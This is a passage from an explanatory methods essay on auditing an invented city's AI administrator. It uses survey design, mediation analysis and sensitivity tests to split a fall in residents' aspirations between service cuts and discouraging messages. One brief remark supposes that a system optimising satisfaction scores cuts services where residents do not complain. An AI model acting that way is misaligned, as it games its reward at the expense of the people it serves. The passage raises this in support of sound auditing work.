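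Asking about aspirations and expectations separately matters because an honest letter about a long wait should change what a resident expects, even if she wants the trade as much as before. A question about her "hopes" would not distinguish between the two. Recording her current position matters too. If a tenant moves from three rooms to two and still wants four, she now wants two more rooms instead of one, so asking only how much more she wants would make her aspiration seem to have risen when it hasn't changed.

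The word "expect" is ambiguous. *Interpreting expectations* separates *predictive* expectations, about how a service will be, from *normative* ones, about how it should be, and finds that citizens interpret questions about expectations very differently. A survey can avoid the word by asking "How long do you think you will wait?" and "How long should anyone have to wait?" Neither answer is an aspiration, because a resident may predict an eleven-month wait, believe that the city owes everyone a place within two months, and no longer want the place.

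To measure predictions, Orkin and colleagues also gave each respondent ten buttons to spread over four ranges of future income or assets, with more buttons on the more likely ranges. The averages from the buttons correlated with answers to the direct question at 0.87 for assets and 0.89 for income. A city that needs only average expectations could probably use the direct question, but the buttons would also show how uncertain people are.

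Combining the answers into one index requires weights. In *Measuring Aspirations*, Bernard and Taffesse (2012) proposed an instrument, tested in Ethiopia, that weights the dimensions separately for each person. This respects differences between people, but a person's weights can change. Suppose a resident's desired income scores 80 and her desired home scores 40. With equal weights, her index is 60. If she later gives income a quarter of the weight and the home three quarters, her index falls to 50, even though she still wants the same income and home. Holding each person's weights at their first-survey values, and reporting changes in the weights separately, prevents this.

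Bernard and Taffesse add that such surveys need experienced interviewers who can probe an answer. The interviewers should also be independent of the AI system, because a survey conducted by the system would be another of its messages.

### A changed aspiration or a changed use of the scale

Respondents can easily reinterpret a rating scale, but have little scope to reinterpret a question answered in number of rooms, years of schooling or inflation-adjusted money. A resident who calls her career plans "fairly ambitious" in both years may have kept her plans, or she may have lowered both her plans and her idea of what counts as ambitious.

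Quality-of-life researchers call this problem *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as observed change that is not fully explained by change in the thing being measured. One cause is *recalibration*, a change in the respondent's internal standard. Someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. Other causes are changes in which parts of life matter most, as with the weights above, and changes in what the concept means to the respondent.

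In a common check called the *then-test*, people at the second survey rate their earlier situation again by their present standards. Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005), in *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, used it with 117 toothless patients who received new dentures. Average quality of life was 75.0 before treatment and 73.2 three months later, so the dentures seemed not to have helped. But when the patients rated their quality of life before treatment again, the average was 69.2, which implied an improvement of four points.

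Errors of memory could also produce a lower second rating. Prati reports that people on average understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives have improved. The then-test may therefore replace one bias with another, as the title of *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* suggests. Asking the same question in both districts would cancel a memory bias that was equal in both. The bias may differ, however, because Prati also finds that unhappy people exaggerate how much things have worsened, and one district may be unhappier than the other.

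The correction can still matter a great deal. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) used retrospective answers to adjust American surveys for changes in the scale and found that well-being had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

A researcher studying aspirations shouldn't remove everything that health researchers call response shift. Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences among its possible causes, and *Response shifting*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, describes patients who lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. Lower standards are a nuisance in a study of dentures, but in the invented city they may be the effect under investigation, and a correction that removed them would hide a real loss of aspiration.

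*Anchoring vignettes* test how people use the scale without relying on their memory. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how they rate the fictional people reveal differences in how they use the scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. One vignette described Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. Comparing each respondent's self-rating with their ratings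 of the vignettes reversed the ranking of the two countries.

The city could describe Marta, who wants to qualify as an electrician, and ask residents to rate how ambitious her plans and their own are. If a resident rates his plans level with Marta's one year and below hers the next, his plans have probably become more modest, even if he calls them "fairly ambitious" both times. If his ratings of both fall together, he is probably using the scale differently.

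King and colleagues' method depends on two assumptions. Respondents must apply the scale to themselves the same way they apply it to the fictional people, and everyone must understand each description the same way. An AI system's messages could violate the second assumption. After a year of letters calling the electrician's course a long shot, residents may picture Marta as a dreamer, while people in the other district picture an ordinary apprentice. Describing her plans concretely, without hinting at her chances, reduces that risk. Where an aspiration can be counted in rooms or years, asking for that number is still safer.

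### How poor service records distort the result

Random errors in service records cancel out in an average, but they lead an analyst to underestimate how strongly services affect aspirations. The analyst then attributes the rest of that effect to the messages.

In the invented city, each additional 2.25 months of waiting counts as the loss of one unit of service. The average wait rose from 4.25 months to 8.75, so services fell by 2 units. Under the old messages, each lost unit lowers aspirations by 2 points, so the service effect is −4 and the remaining −6 is the effect of the new messages.

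Now suppose the service records contain random errors. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects true differences. In the city, the true variance of services within each district is 3. If the errors add a variance of 2, reliability is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Some residents whose records show poor service actually had good service, and the reverse, so the recorded groups differ less in their aspirations than the true groups do. The estimated slope, which is the covariance of services and aspirations divided by the variance of recorded services, becomes

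(2 × 3)/(3 + 2) = 1.2 points per unit.

The average fall in services is still 2 units, because random errors cancel in an average. Services then appear to explain 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 points of the fall in aspirations, and the messages appear to explain the other 7.6.

| Reliability of service records | Estimated slope | Apparent effect of services | Left for the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
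| 0.8 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −6.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −2.4 | −7.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −8.4 |

When services have got worse, poor service records make some of the services' effect on aspirations look like an effect of the messages. Schuler and colleagues describe the same result in general terms. With linear models and a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often consider acceptable, the estimated indirect effect is about 20% too small. Random error in the aspiration survey is less serious because it makes the estimates less precise but doesn't cause the services' effect to be attributed to the messages.

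If the investigator knows the reliability, the simplest correction is to divide the slope by it, which gives 1.2/0.6 = 2. The investigator can estimate the reliability by comparing two independent records of the same services for a sample of residents, such as the city's ledger and the college's register. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the records equals the reliability of each. Two records copied from the same entry would agree perfectly even if the entry were wrong, so their correlation would not measure reliability.

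The comparison has to be made within districts. If equal numbers of residents from both districts are pooled, the gap between the districts adds 1 to the true variance, and reliability appears to be 4/6, or 0.67. Dividing by that figure gives a slope of 1.8 and still attributes 6.4 points of the fall to the messages. The correction also increases uncertainty. A margin of ±0.6 points around the −2.4 becomes ±1 around the −4, before allowing for uncertainty in the reliability itself. Schuler and colleagues note that some researchers therefore prefer the biased but more precise estimate for testing whether an effect exists. Bias is a greater problem than imprecision when dividing the fall between messages and service changes.

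A reliability correction doesn't help when all the errors are in the same direction. If the AI system's summaries omit one of the two lost units for every resident, the slope is still 2 and the records still correlate well with the truth. Services then appear to explain only 2 points, and messages the other 8.

If services improved, the distortion changes direction, and poor records make the messages look less harmful than they are. Suppose better services added 4 points while the messages took away 6, for a net fall of 2. With a reliability of 0.6, services would seem to add only 2.4 points, and the estimated harm from the messages would be 4.4 points instead of 6.

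## Splitting the fall from existing records

Suppose the AI system has been running for two years and nobody ran a trial. An auditor gets a file with each resident's district, background, services and aspiration index. Mediation analysis lets her estimate how much of the ten-point fall came through services. Whether she should trust the estimate depends on how the system decided who got which services. We assume throughout that the service records are accurate, since random errors in them would make part of the services' effect look like an effect of the messages.

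### Multiply, then subtract

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate how the administration changed services. The average wait rose from 4.25 to 8.75 months, a loss of 2 units of service.
2. Estimate how services relate to aspirations among people under the same administration. In the old district, people who waited two months have an average index of 62 and people who waited eleven have 54. Those waits are 4 units apart, so each unit goes with 2 points.
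3. Multiply the two estimates: −2 × 2 = −4 points through services.
4. Subtract the result from the total: −10 − (−4) = −6 points left over.

The leftover six points include the effect of everything about the new administration except the services in the auditor's file, so she can't attribute them to the messages alone. If the city also closed a walk-in office where staff used to encourage people, and nobody recorded the closure, the six points include the effect of that loss too.

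The psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised this procedure in 1986 and told researchers to check first for a total effect. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that this check is unnecessary, because two effects can cancel. If better services had raised the index by 6 points and discouraging letters had lowered it by 6, the total effect would be zero even though the letters did harm.

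Step 2 used the old district. In the AI system's district, the averages at the same two waits are 60.5 and 46.5, so each unit goes with 3.5 points. Services then account for −7 and the messages for −3. Both splits are correct, for the reasons given earlier about order, and one equation holds them both:

Y = 60 − 3A + 2S + 1.5(A × S).

Here A is 1 in the AI system's district and 0 in the old one. S is a resident's services relative to the old district's average, so it averages 0 in the old district and −2 in the AI system's district. The last term, the interaction, raises the slope on S from 2 to 3.5 when the messages are new.

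Many analysts leave that term out. Their regression then fits a single slope to both districts. This slope is an average of 2 and 3.5, weighted by the number of people in each district and by how much services vary there.

| Regression | Slope | Through services | Left for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old district's slope | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| AI district's slope | 3.5 | −7 | −3 |
| One slope, equal samples | 2.75 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
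| One slope, three times as many people from the old district | 2.375 | −4.75 | −5.25 |

In the last two rows, the split changes because the survey team visited more homes in one district, and neither row contains information that an official would ask for.

The *mediation formula* does the same job without assuming straight lines. For the message rule of administration a, the effect through services is

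Σₛ E[Y | A = a, S = s] × {P(S = s | A = 1) − P(S = s | A = 0)}.

The formula multiplies the average aspiration at each level of service by the change in the share of people at that level, then adds the results. With the old messages this gives 62 × (0.25 − 0.75) + 54 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −4, and with the new ones −7. To allow for age or schooling, the auditor can apply the formula within each group of similar residents and average the results over the groups.

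### What has to be true of the records

The formula always returns a number. For the number to be an effect, Imai and colleagues require what they call *sequential ignorability*. Write Y(a, s) for a resident's aspirations under administration a with services s, S(a) for the services that she would get under a, and X for her background before the system arrived. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". For all values of a, a′ and s, the assumption is

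{Y(a′, s), S(a)} ⊥ A | X

Y(a′, s) ⊥ S(a) | A = a, X.

The first line requires that, among residents with the same background, who lives under the AI system is as good as random. The invented city chose the district itself, so the auditor would have to know the city's reasons and include them in X. A city that drew twenty districts out of forty by lot could easily defend this assumption. With only two districts, even a coin toss would not help much, because a factory closing in one of them would look like an effect of the system.

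The second line concerns services, and randomising the administration does not make it hold. It requires that, among residents of the same district with the same recorded background, waiting two months rather than eleven is as good as random. This is doubtful because administrations usually have reasons for making some people wait longer than others.

Suppose half the residents of each district live in neighbourhoods that have recently lost jobs. The old staff knew which neighbourhoods these were, and the AI system sees the same employment reports, but the auditor has neither this knowledge nor the reports. In the old district, 45% of people from those neighbourhoods waited eleven months, compared with 5% of everyone else. Apart from any effect of the wait, job losses lowered aspirations by 7.5 points.

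People from the affected neighbourhoods then make up 90% of the long waiters but only 37% of the short waiters. That difference alone puts the long waiters 4 points behind (0.533 × 7.5), half of the auditor's 8-point gap. The true slope is therefore 1 point per unit instead of 2. Services account for −2 and the messages for −8, instead of the −4 and −6 she reported. The total of −10 is still right because the job losses are equally common in both districts.

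The slope can also come out too small if the system gives its shortest waits to places where people have become discouraged, because good services then coincide with low aspirations.

In the second line, a′ need not equal a, so a resident's services under one administration must also be unrelated to how she would react under the *other*. Robins and colleagues show how this can fail in a hypothetical pair of studies of ivermectin, a drug that treats river blindness but harms some patients' eyes. One study is a trial that assigns the drug at random and has a clinic to treat the side effect. In the other, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and they have no clinic. Comparing the two studies shows the clinic's effect when everyone takes the drug, but not its effect on people who chose to take it, because they are also more willing to visit a clinic and the trial mixes them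 with everybody else.

A city resident who would have got a shorter wait from the old staff by ringing every week may also be more likely to argue with a discouraging chat reply. An auditor can therefore defend an estimate of the controlled direct effect, which fixes one level of service for everyone, more easily than an estimate of the natural direct effect.

### How much hidden difference would change the answer

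Nobody can check the second line against the file, so the auditor should work out how wrong it would have to be to matter. The *sensitivity analysis* that Imai and colleagues propose represents the hidden causes with a single number, ρ. This is the correlation between the variation in services that administration and background don't explain and the variation in aspirations that administration, background and services don't explain. If the assumption holds, ρ is zero. Job losses that worsen services and lower aspirations make it positive.

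For any chosen ρ, the corrected slope is

(σ_Y / σ_S) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))],

where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of aspirations and services within the district and r is their correlation. Take σ_Y = 10, σ_S = √3 and r = 0.346, which reproduce the old district's slope of 2 when ρ is zero.

| ρ | Corrected slope | Through services | Left for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.48 | 5.0 | −9.9 | −0.1 |
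| −0.20 | 3.1 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| 0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.18 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −8.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

The auditor can't learn from the table which row she is in, because Imai and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the data fit every ρ between −1 and 1 equally well, and so fit any effect through services. But she can ask which hidden cause would put her in a given row. The size of ρ is the square root of the product of two shares: how much of the leftover variation in services the hidden cause explains, and how much of the leftover variation in aspirations it explains. The job losses explain 21.3% of the leftover variation in services and 15.5% of that in aspirations, which gives √(0.213 × 0.155) = 0.18.

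Recorded variables provide a benchmark for how strong a hidden factor might be. If schooling is the strongest background factor in the file and explains 5% of the variation in both services and aspirations, a hidden factor as strong as schooling would produce a ρ of 0.05 and barely change the split. To reduce the message effect to zero, a hidden factor would have to explain nearly half of the variation in both, and the system would have to be giving better services to people whose aspirations were low for other reasons. So in this file, it is fairly safe to conclude that the messages did some harm, but the evidence that service changes did some harm is weaker.

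The sign of ρ matters as much as its size. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and the analysis attributed 0.51 of that to greater concern for public order. The estimated mediated effect keeps its sign unless ρ falls below −0.68, but with sampling error included, an effect of zero can't be ruled out once ρ falls to about −0.49. The obvious hidden cause was political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about order and are in some cases more sympathetic to the Klan, which makes ρ positive, so the finding holds.

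This analysis covers only hidden causes that came before the new administration, not causes that the administration itself produced, such as residents deciding not to apply.

### When services and messages always go together

An auditor of an AI system has one advantage over an auditor of human officials, because the system's inputs may be on file. If the system set every wait using only logged inputs, adjusting for all of them would remove the hidden causes in its district. But residents with identical inputs would then have identical waits, so the auditor could not compare them to see what a different wait does. Sequential ignorability therefore includes a condition called *overlap* or *positivity*, which requires that among similar people, every level of service has some chance of occurring under both administrations. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional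 Indirect Effects*, remarks that analysts pay a fair amount of attention to this condition for total effects but too little for mediated ones.

The same problem arises if the auditor compares messages within the system's own districts instead of comparing districts, because the system picks services and messages from the same inputs. Suppose it cut services for 4,000 people and sent 98% of them a softening message, such as "many people are happier with a shorter course". Only 80 people had the cut without the message, so any estimate from the file of the message's effect after a cut depends on those 80.

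With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference is about ±2.2 points. If the system had sent the message to half of the 4,000 people, the margin would have been ±0.6 points. An auditor who reports "n = 4,000" therefore misleads readers, because the file is only as informative as a comparison of about 314 people, half of whom received the message.

The 80 are also unlikely to be typical, because the system had some reason to treat them differently. Perhaps they had complained before, or had written in a language for which it had no softening template. Weighting doesn't fix the comparison, since each of the 80 would represent 50 people, and one resident who answers 40 points lower than she might have on another day would move the estimate by half a point. If the auditor divides the 80 among twenty neighbourhoods to adjust for job losses, she has four people in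 each.

A regression will still produce an estimate from such data. If one kind of resident always got the softening message, the software estimates how they would have responded without it by extending a line fitted to other kinds of resident, and its reported margin of error is valid only if that line is right. The auditor can check for this problem before any modelling by making a table that counts people by message, service level and background. She can then restrict her claim to the kinds of people who sometimes got the softening message and sometimes didn't, which is more honest but may exclude most of those who lost services.

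### When messages stop people from applying

When a discouraging message keeps a resident from applying, her file shows only poor service followed by low aspirations, so the procedure above attributes the drop in her aspirations to services rather than to the message.

Suppose that half a unit of the 2 units of service lost was lost because messages led fewer people to apply. At 2 points per unit, 1 of the 4 points counted as "through services" then came from messages. Funding more places would not recover that point, because those people would still not apply.

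Applications also distort the slope, because people who apply get more services and may want the trade more. Since the messages affect applications, applications are a *post-treatment* or *exposure-induced confounder*, which is a confounder that the cause itself affects.

Adding applications to the regression as another background variable can distort the estimate of the messages' effect in two ways. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025), a Meta paper about online experiments, describes both problems for outcomes measured partway through an experiment, which play the same part as applications here. First, the messages affect aspirations partly by changing whether people apply, and holding applications fixed removes that part of the effect from the estimate. Second, if something unrecorded also affects both applying and aspirations, the adjustment creates a difference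 where there was none, which is known as *collider bias*.

To see the second problem, suppose the new messages affect only who applies and change nobody's aspirations. Each district has 100 determined residents with an index of 70 and 100 hesitant ones with an index of 50, and the file doesn't record who belongs to which group.

| | Determined applicants | Hesitant applicants | Average index, applicants | Average index, non-applicants |
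|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 90 | 50 | 62.9 | 53.3 |
| New messages | 50 | 10 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Both districts average 60, yet applicants under the new messages score 3.8 points higher than applicants under the old ones, and so do non-applicants. This is because the discouraging letters have removed most hesitant people from the applicants and added determined people to the non-applicants. An auditor who compared applicants with applicants and non-applicants with non-applicants would wrongly conclude that discouragement raises aspirations, and would miss a real harm of up to 3.8 points.

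She can't fix this by sorting residents by whether they would have applied under the old letters, because she never observes that for people in the new district. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) therefore treats the problem as missing data and offers a sensitivity analysis for it.

*Sequential g-estimation* avoids the trap by including applications in one stage and leaving them out of the next. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) brought the method from biostatistics to political scientists who were controlling for variables on the causal path. In the city it would work as follows.

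1. Regress aspirations on administration, services, background and applications, with a separate services slope for each administration. Keep only the slopes.
2. Use the slopes to move everyone's score to one level of service. At the new average, an old-district resident who waited two months goes from 62 to 56 and one who waited eleven goes from 54 to 56. In the AI system's district, 60.5 and 46.5 both become 50.
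3. Compare the adjusted scores between districts, allowing for background but not for applications.

The answer is −6, the effect of the new messages given the new services. Applications helped to get the slopes right in the first step, and their absence from the third lets the messages' effect through applying count in full. (The slopes here are those of the earlier table, as if applications had not distorted them.)

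The method requires weaker assumptions than sequential ignorability. *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) gives the conditions as Y(a, s) ⊥ A | X and Y(a, s) ⊥ S | X, A, Z, plus overlap, where Z denotes the post-treatment confounders. The auditor can now adjust for applications, and each independence condition involves only one administration at a time. The job losses remain a problem because they are in neither X nor Z.

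In return, she gives up estimating the effect through services. She gets only the effect of the messages at the service level she chose, which may differ at another level, according to *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015), as it does here between −3 and −6. Subtracting a controlled effect from the total doesn't recover the effect through services either. With the old services, the subtraction leaves −7, the loss the city would reverse by restoring those services under the new messages. That figure is useful, but Miles shows that such a remainder can differ from zero even when the cause never changed the mediator, because it also includes interactions.

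The simplest version of the method also requires services to matter equally to people who applied and people who didn't, though *Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) offers a way to relax this. The overlap condition is harder to meet. Housing support that the city pays automatically can vary among non-applicants, but nobody gets a place on the electrician's course without applying. For the course, the auditor would do better to use the service on offer instead of the service received, measuring it as the wait that an applicant with that resident's background would have faced. A resident's decision not to apply doesn't change that wait, so a place lost through discouragement is correctly counted as an effect of the messages.

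The other option is to use interventional effects, which replace each person's services with a random draw from those of similar people. They are meant to capture an effect through services, and the auditor can calculate them when messages influence applications, provided she has recorded the applications.

Miles devised the test that Chen and Lin applied to these effects, and showed that the effects can fail it. Suppose half the residents are easily discouraged. Under the new messages, the share of them with a training place drops from 80% to 40%, but having a place doesn't change what they want. Among the other half, the share stays at 60%, and a place raises aspirations by 20 points. Nobody in the city wants less because of a lost place. But an interventional analysis compares a lottery for places at the old overall rate of 70% with one at the new rate of 50%. The second half would lose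 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and the first half nothing, so the estimated effect for the city is −2 points. Multiplying the average change in places by their average effect gives the same result.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop these effects, had anticipated such a case but thought it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles answers that anyone who wants to rule it out must state that as an assumption. Even under that assumption, he proves, the estimate can have the wrong sign when everyone it concerns was affected in the same direction. Such settings are also less unusual here than in medicine. A system that learns from satisfaction scores is rewarded for making cuts where people don't react to them. If the people whose ratings don't react are also those whose aspirations don't, these cuts will produce the pattern in Miles's proof.

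An interventional effect can still be read as a forecast of what would happen if the city handed out places by lottery in the new proportions instead of the old. The parts need not add up to the ten points, because they divide the difference between two such lotteries. An auditor may report the effect as this kind of forecast, but not as the reason residents' hopes fell.

### Should anyone do this at all?

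Some methodologists think that analyses of this kind do more harm than good. Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments cannot overcome certain problems that arise mainly in studying mediators. A later critique, *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, says that statisticians have made these points for decades, yet nearly every issue of the leading social and personality psychology journals contains such an analysis. It recommends methods based on experimental design instead.

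The blog Data Colada describes another fault, which it says affects "virtually every published mediation analysis". The estimated effect of the mediator in the regression also includes the effects of omitted mediators that are correlated with it. Long waits in the city may go with crowded classes and worn-out teachers, and if the records cover only the waits, the slope will include the effects of all three. That is tolerable when judging services as a whole, but not when deciding whether to spend money on shortening the queue. Rohrer and colleagues (2022), writing about the path models that psychologists use, doubt that a single study, let alone a single analysis, can often settle a claim about process.

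Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), who defend the study of causal mechanisms in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, agree that the common methods depend on untestable assumptions and are often inappropriate even when those assumptions hold. They also accept that no statistical method can recover information the data don't contain. But they argue that mechanisms are "too important to abandon" and that most research depends on some untestable assumption. Researchers should therefore state the assumption, show how far the result depends on it, and look for designs that rely on weaker assumptions.

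For this auditor the critics' argument is stronger, although not for every use of the method. The defenders' case is strongest where nobody can intervene on the mediator and the alternative is to say nothing. Here the city controls both the letters and the allocation, so it can run an experiment. The assumptions are also harder to defend than for most causes, because the AI system allocates and writes from the same inputs. The critics' objections matter less when studying past effects. If the system has already closed down, its records are all there is, and a range from −2 to −4 for services, with reasons, is better than a guess. A third option is to test only whether the mediator could explain the whole effect, as Kwon and Roth (2026) do in *Testing Mechanisms*. This is an easier question, and it avoids assumptions about how people came to have the mediator.

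### Before accepting a finding from records

An auditor who receives someone else's split, or is about to sign her own, can put these questions to it.

1. Does the finding name its comparison? "The new messages, given the new services, lowered the index by 6 points" is a claim that someone could test. "Messages account for 60%" is not.
2. Did the analyst let the slope differ between the two administrations, and report both slopes?
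3. Do the services come before the aspirations in time, and is there an aspiration survey from before the system arrived?
4. Did the analyst obtain the full list of inputs that the system used to allocate services, and name those missing from the file?
5. How many people had each combination of message and service, within groups of similar background? The smallest of those counts limits the precision, whatever the size of the file.
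6. What happened to application rates when the messages changed? If they fell, the analyst should have defined services as what was on offer, or used a method that allows for applications without holding them fixed.
7. At what ρ does the conclusion reverse, in which direction would the likeliest hidden cause push it, and how does that cause compare with the strongest recorded one?
8. What else changed with the administration that would end up in the part "left for messages"?
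9. Would the city do the same thing at both ends of the plausible range? If services explain somewhere between −2 and −4 and the letters need rewriting either way, the records are good enough to act on. If the choice between more training places and new letters turns on where in the range the truth lies, the city needs a trial.

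## Testing whether service changes could explain the whole fall

An auditor who can't defend a split of the ten points may still be able to use Kwon and Roth's test to answer the easier question of whether the service changes alone could have produced the fall. If they couldn't, something else about the new administration also affected aspirations.

The hypothesis tested here, the *sharp null of full mediation*, is that each resident would have the same aspirations under either administration if she received the same services. In the earlier notation, Y(0, s) = Y(1, s) for every resident and every level of services s. The null is "sharp" because it concerns individuals, not averages. If the system's letters discouraged half the residents and encouraged the other half equally, their average effect would be zero, but the sharp null would still be false.

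### A worked case

The calculation is easiest when services have only two levels, so this example uses a new set of invented figures. After two years under each administration, the auditor records whether each person still has the services they started with and whether their aspiration index is low, say below 40.

| Share of all residents | Old administration | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Kept services, low aspirations | 15% | 25% |
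| Kept services, higher aspirations | 75% | 35% |
| Lost services | 10% | 40% |

If the two populations were alike at the start, and everyone who would have lost services under the old administration also loses them under the system, then 60% of residents keep their services either way, 30% lose them only under the system, and 10% lose them either way.

Everyone who kept services under the system belongs to the 60%, including the 25% with low aspirations. If only services mattered, those people would also have had low aspirations under the old administration, because they would have had the same services. The top row of the old column would then be at least 25%, but it is 15%. So at least 10% of the population have low aspirations under the system but would have had higher aspirations under the old administration with the same services.

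Among the 60%, the share with low aspirations was at most 15/60, or 25%, under the old administration. Under the system it is 25/60, or 41.7%. The rise is therefore at least 16.7 percentage points. It could be larger, because some of the 15% may be people who would lose their services under the system. If all of them would, nobody in the 60% had low aspirations before, and the rise is 41.7 points.

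Comparing people who kept services in one district with people who kept them in the other has the same flaw as comparing applicants with applicants. Suppose the top row had been 15% in both columns. Low aspirations would then be more common among people who kept services under the system (15 in 60, or 25%) than among those who kept them under the old administration (15 in 90, or 17%). But this gap could arise even if no message discouraged anyone, if the 30% who lost services because of the system all had higher aspirations to begin with. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, criticise the regression version of this comparison, in which researchers add the mediator and check whether the treatment's coefficient disappears.

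### The link to instruments

Economists had already worked out most of this reasoning for another purpose. An *instrument* is a variable that shifts some cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. A lottery for training places can serve as an instrument for the effect of training on earnings, provided that the lottery result affects earnings only through training. If the college also sent the losers a discouraging letter, the lottery would no longer be a valid instrument, because the letter could affect their earnings too.

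The sharp null makes the same claim about the switch to the AI administration, namely that it affects aspirations only through services. Kwon and Roth noticed that existing tests of instruments can therefore test the null. For services with two levels they use inequalities that Toru Kitagawa published in 2015. For any range A of the aspiration index,

P(Y ∈ A, kept | old) ≥ P(Y ∈ A, kept | system)

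P(Y ∈ A, lost | system) ≥ P(Y ∈ A, lost | old).

The worked case violates the inequality for people who kept services, because 15% is less than 25%. An economist would normally discard the instrument after finding this, but the auditor concludes that the system also affects aspirations in some way other than through service changes.

Kwon and Roth extended the method to services with several levels or several parts, and wrote a free software package for it. For any service level k, the share of the population whose aspirations changed although they would have had level k either way is at least

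max over A of {P(Y ∈ A, S = k | system) − P(Y ∈ A, S = k | old)} − g,

where g is the share who have level k only under the system. In the worked case g is zero, so the bound is 25% − 15% = 10%.

### What the auditor has to assume

The test requires that people be as good as randomly assigned to the two administrations. This is the first half of sequential ignorability, the assumption behind the splits in the previous section. The test doesn't need the second half, about who gets which services, because the auditor never compares people who kept services with people who lost them. For example, neighbourhoods that lost jobs may wait longer for services and also want less, but this doesn't bias the test as long as such neighbourhoods are equally common under both administrations.

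A factory closure in the system's district alone would still look like an effect of the system through some route other than services. If the districts differ only in recorded ways, the auditor can reweight their residents so that the districts match. If she has surveys from before the system arrived, she can use them to predict what the district would have looked like without it, but she has to predict the whole distribution of aspirations and services, not just the averages, as most before-and-after studies do.

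If the city assigned administrations by district, she also needs many more districts than the invented city's two. Kwon and Roth ran simulations based on a trial that assigned a treatment by local area. With 40 areas, the procedure they recommend rejected a true null 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 80 areas, it did so about 6% of the time.

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that nobody gains services under the system. It is doubtful for an AI allocator, since moving training places from one neighbourhood to another gives services to some people and takes them from others. Kwon and Roth therefore let the investigator allow for some people who gain. If 5% of the population keep services only because of the system, the bound falls from 10% of the population to 5%. If 10% do, it falls to zero. But only 10% of residents lost services under the old administration, so the null can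 hold only if every one of them would have kept services under the system and they all have low aspirations anyway. That is hard to believe, so the conclusion here depends little on monotonicity. It would depend on it much more if the old administration had cut services for 30% of residents.

Finally, the test needs accurate service records. Suppose that only services affect aspirations, which are low for 10% of people who keep their services and 80% of people who lose them. The true shares in the top row are then 9% under the old administration and 6% under the system, as the null requires. If the records list a quarter of the people who lost services as having kept them, the shares become 11% and 14%, and the auditor wrongly concludes that something besides services affected aspirations. If she knows the error rate, and the errors depend on neither aspirations nor the administration, she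 can calculate the true shares and run the test on those.

### A message that did not work only through a service

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment with 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app.

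Among the men who weren't given the information, 23% chose the app, and the information raised that share by 9 percentage points. When the researchers telephoned the men three to five months later, 6% of wives in the group without the information had applied for a job outside the home, and the information had raised that share by 10 points. Bursztyn and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much of the later effect came from the app and how much from a lasting change in what men thought others would disapprove of.

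Kwon and Roth tested whether the app could explain the information's whole effect on wives' job applications. They used the 284 men who had underestimated the others' support, since learning the true number should only make such men more willing to choose the app. If the information affected applications only through the app, wives who applied for jobs without the app should have been no more common in the informed group than in the uninformed group. They were significantly more common (p = 0.02). Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected job applications in at least 11% of the couples who would have declined the app either way. The average effect on those couples was between 11 and 18 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the whole sample. The estimated lower bound stays above zero even if the information led up to 7% of the men to decline the app.

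A single true statement changed what some families did even when they didn't take up the service that came with it. The experiment measured job applications as husbands reported them, which aren't the same as aspirations. It still shows that the test can give a clear answer with fewer than 300 people, if the researchers randomise individuals and the message has a strong effect that doesn't depend on the service.

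### What a rejection leaves open

In Riyadh, the researchers varied only the information, so any effect that didn't run through the app still had to start from the information. The city changed its whole administration, so an auditor who rejects the sharp null there learns that the services in her file can't fully explain the fall, but something other than the messages could explain the rest.

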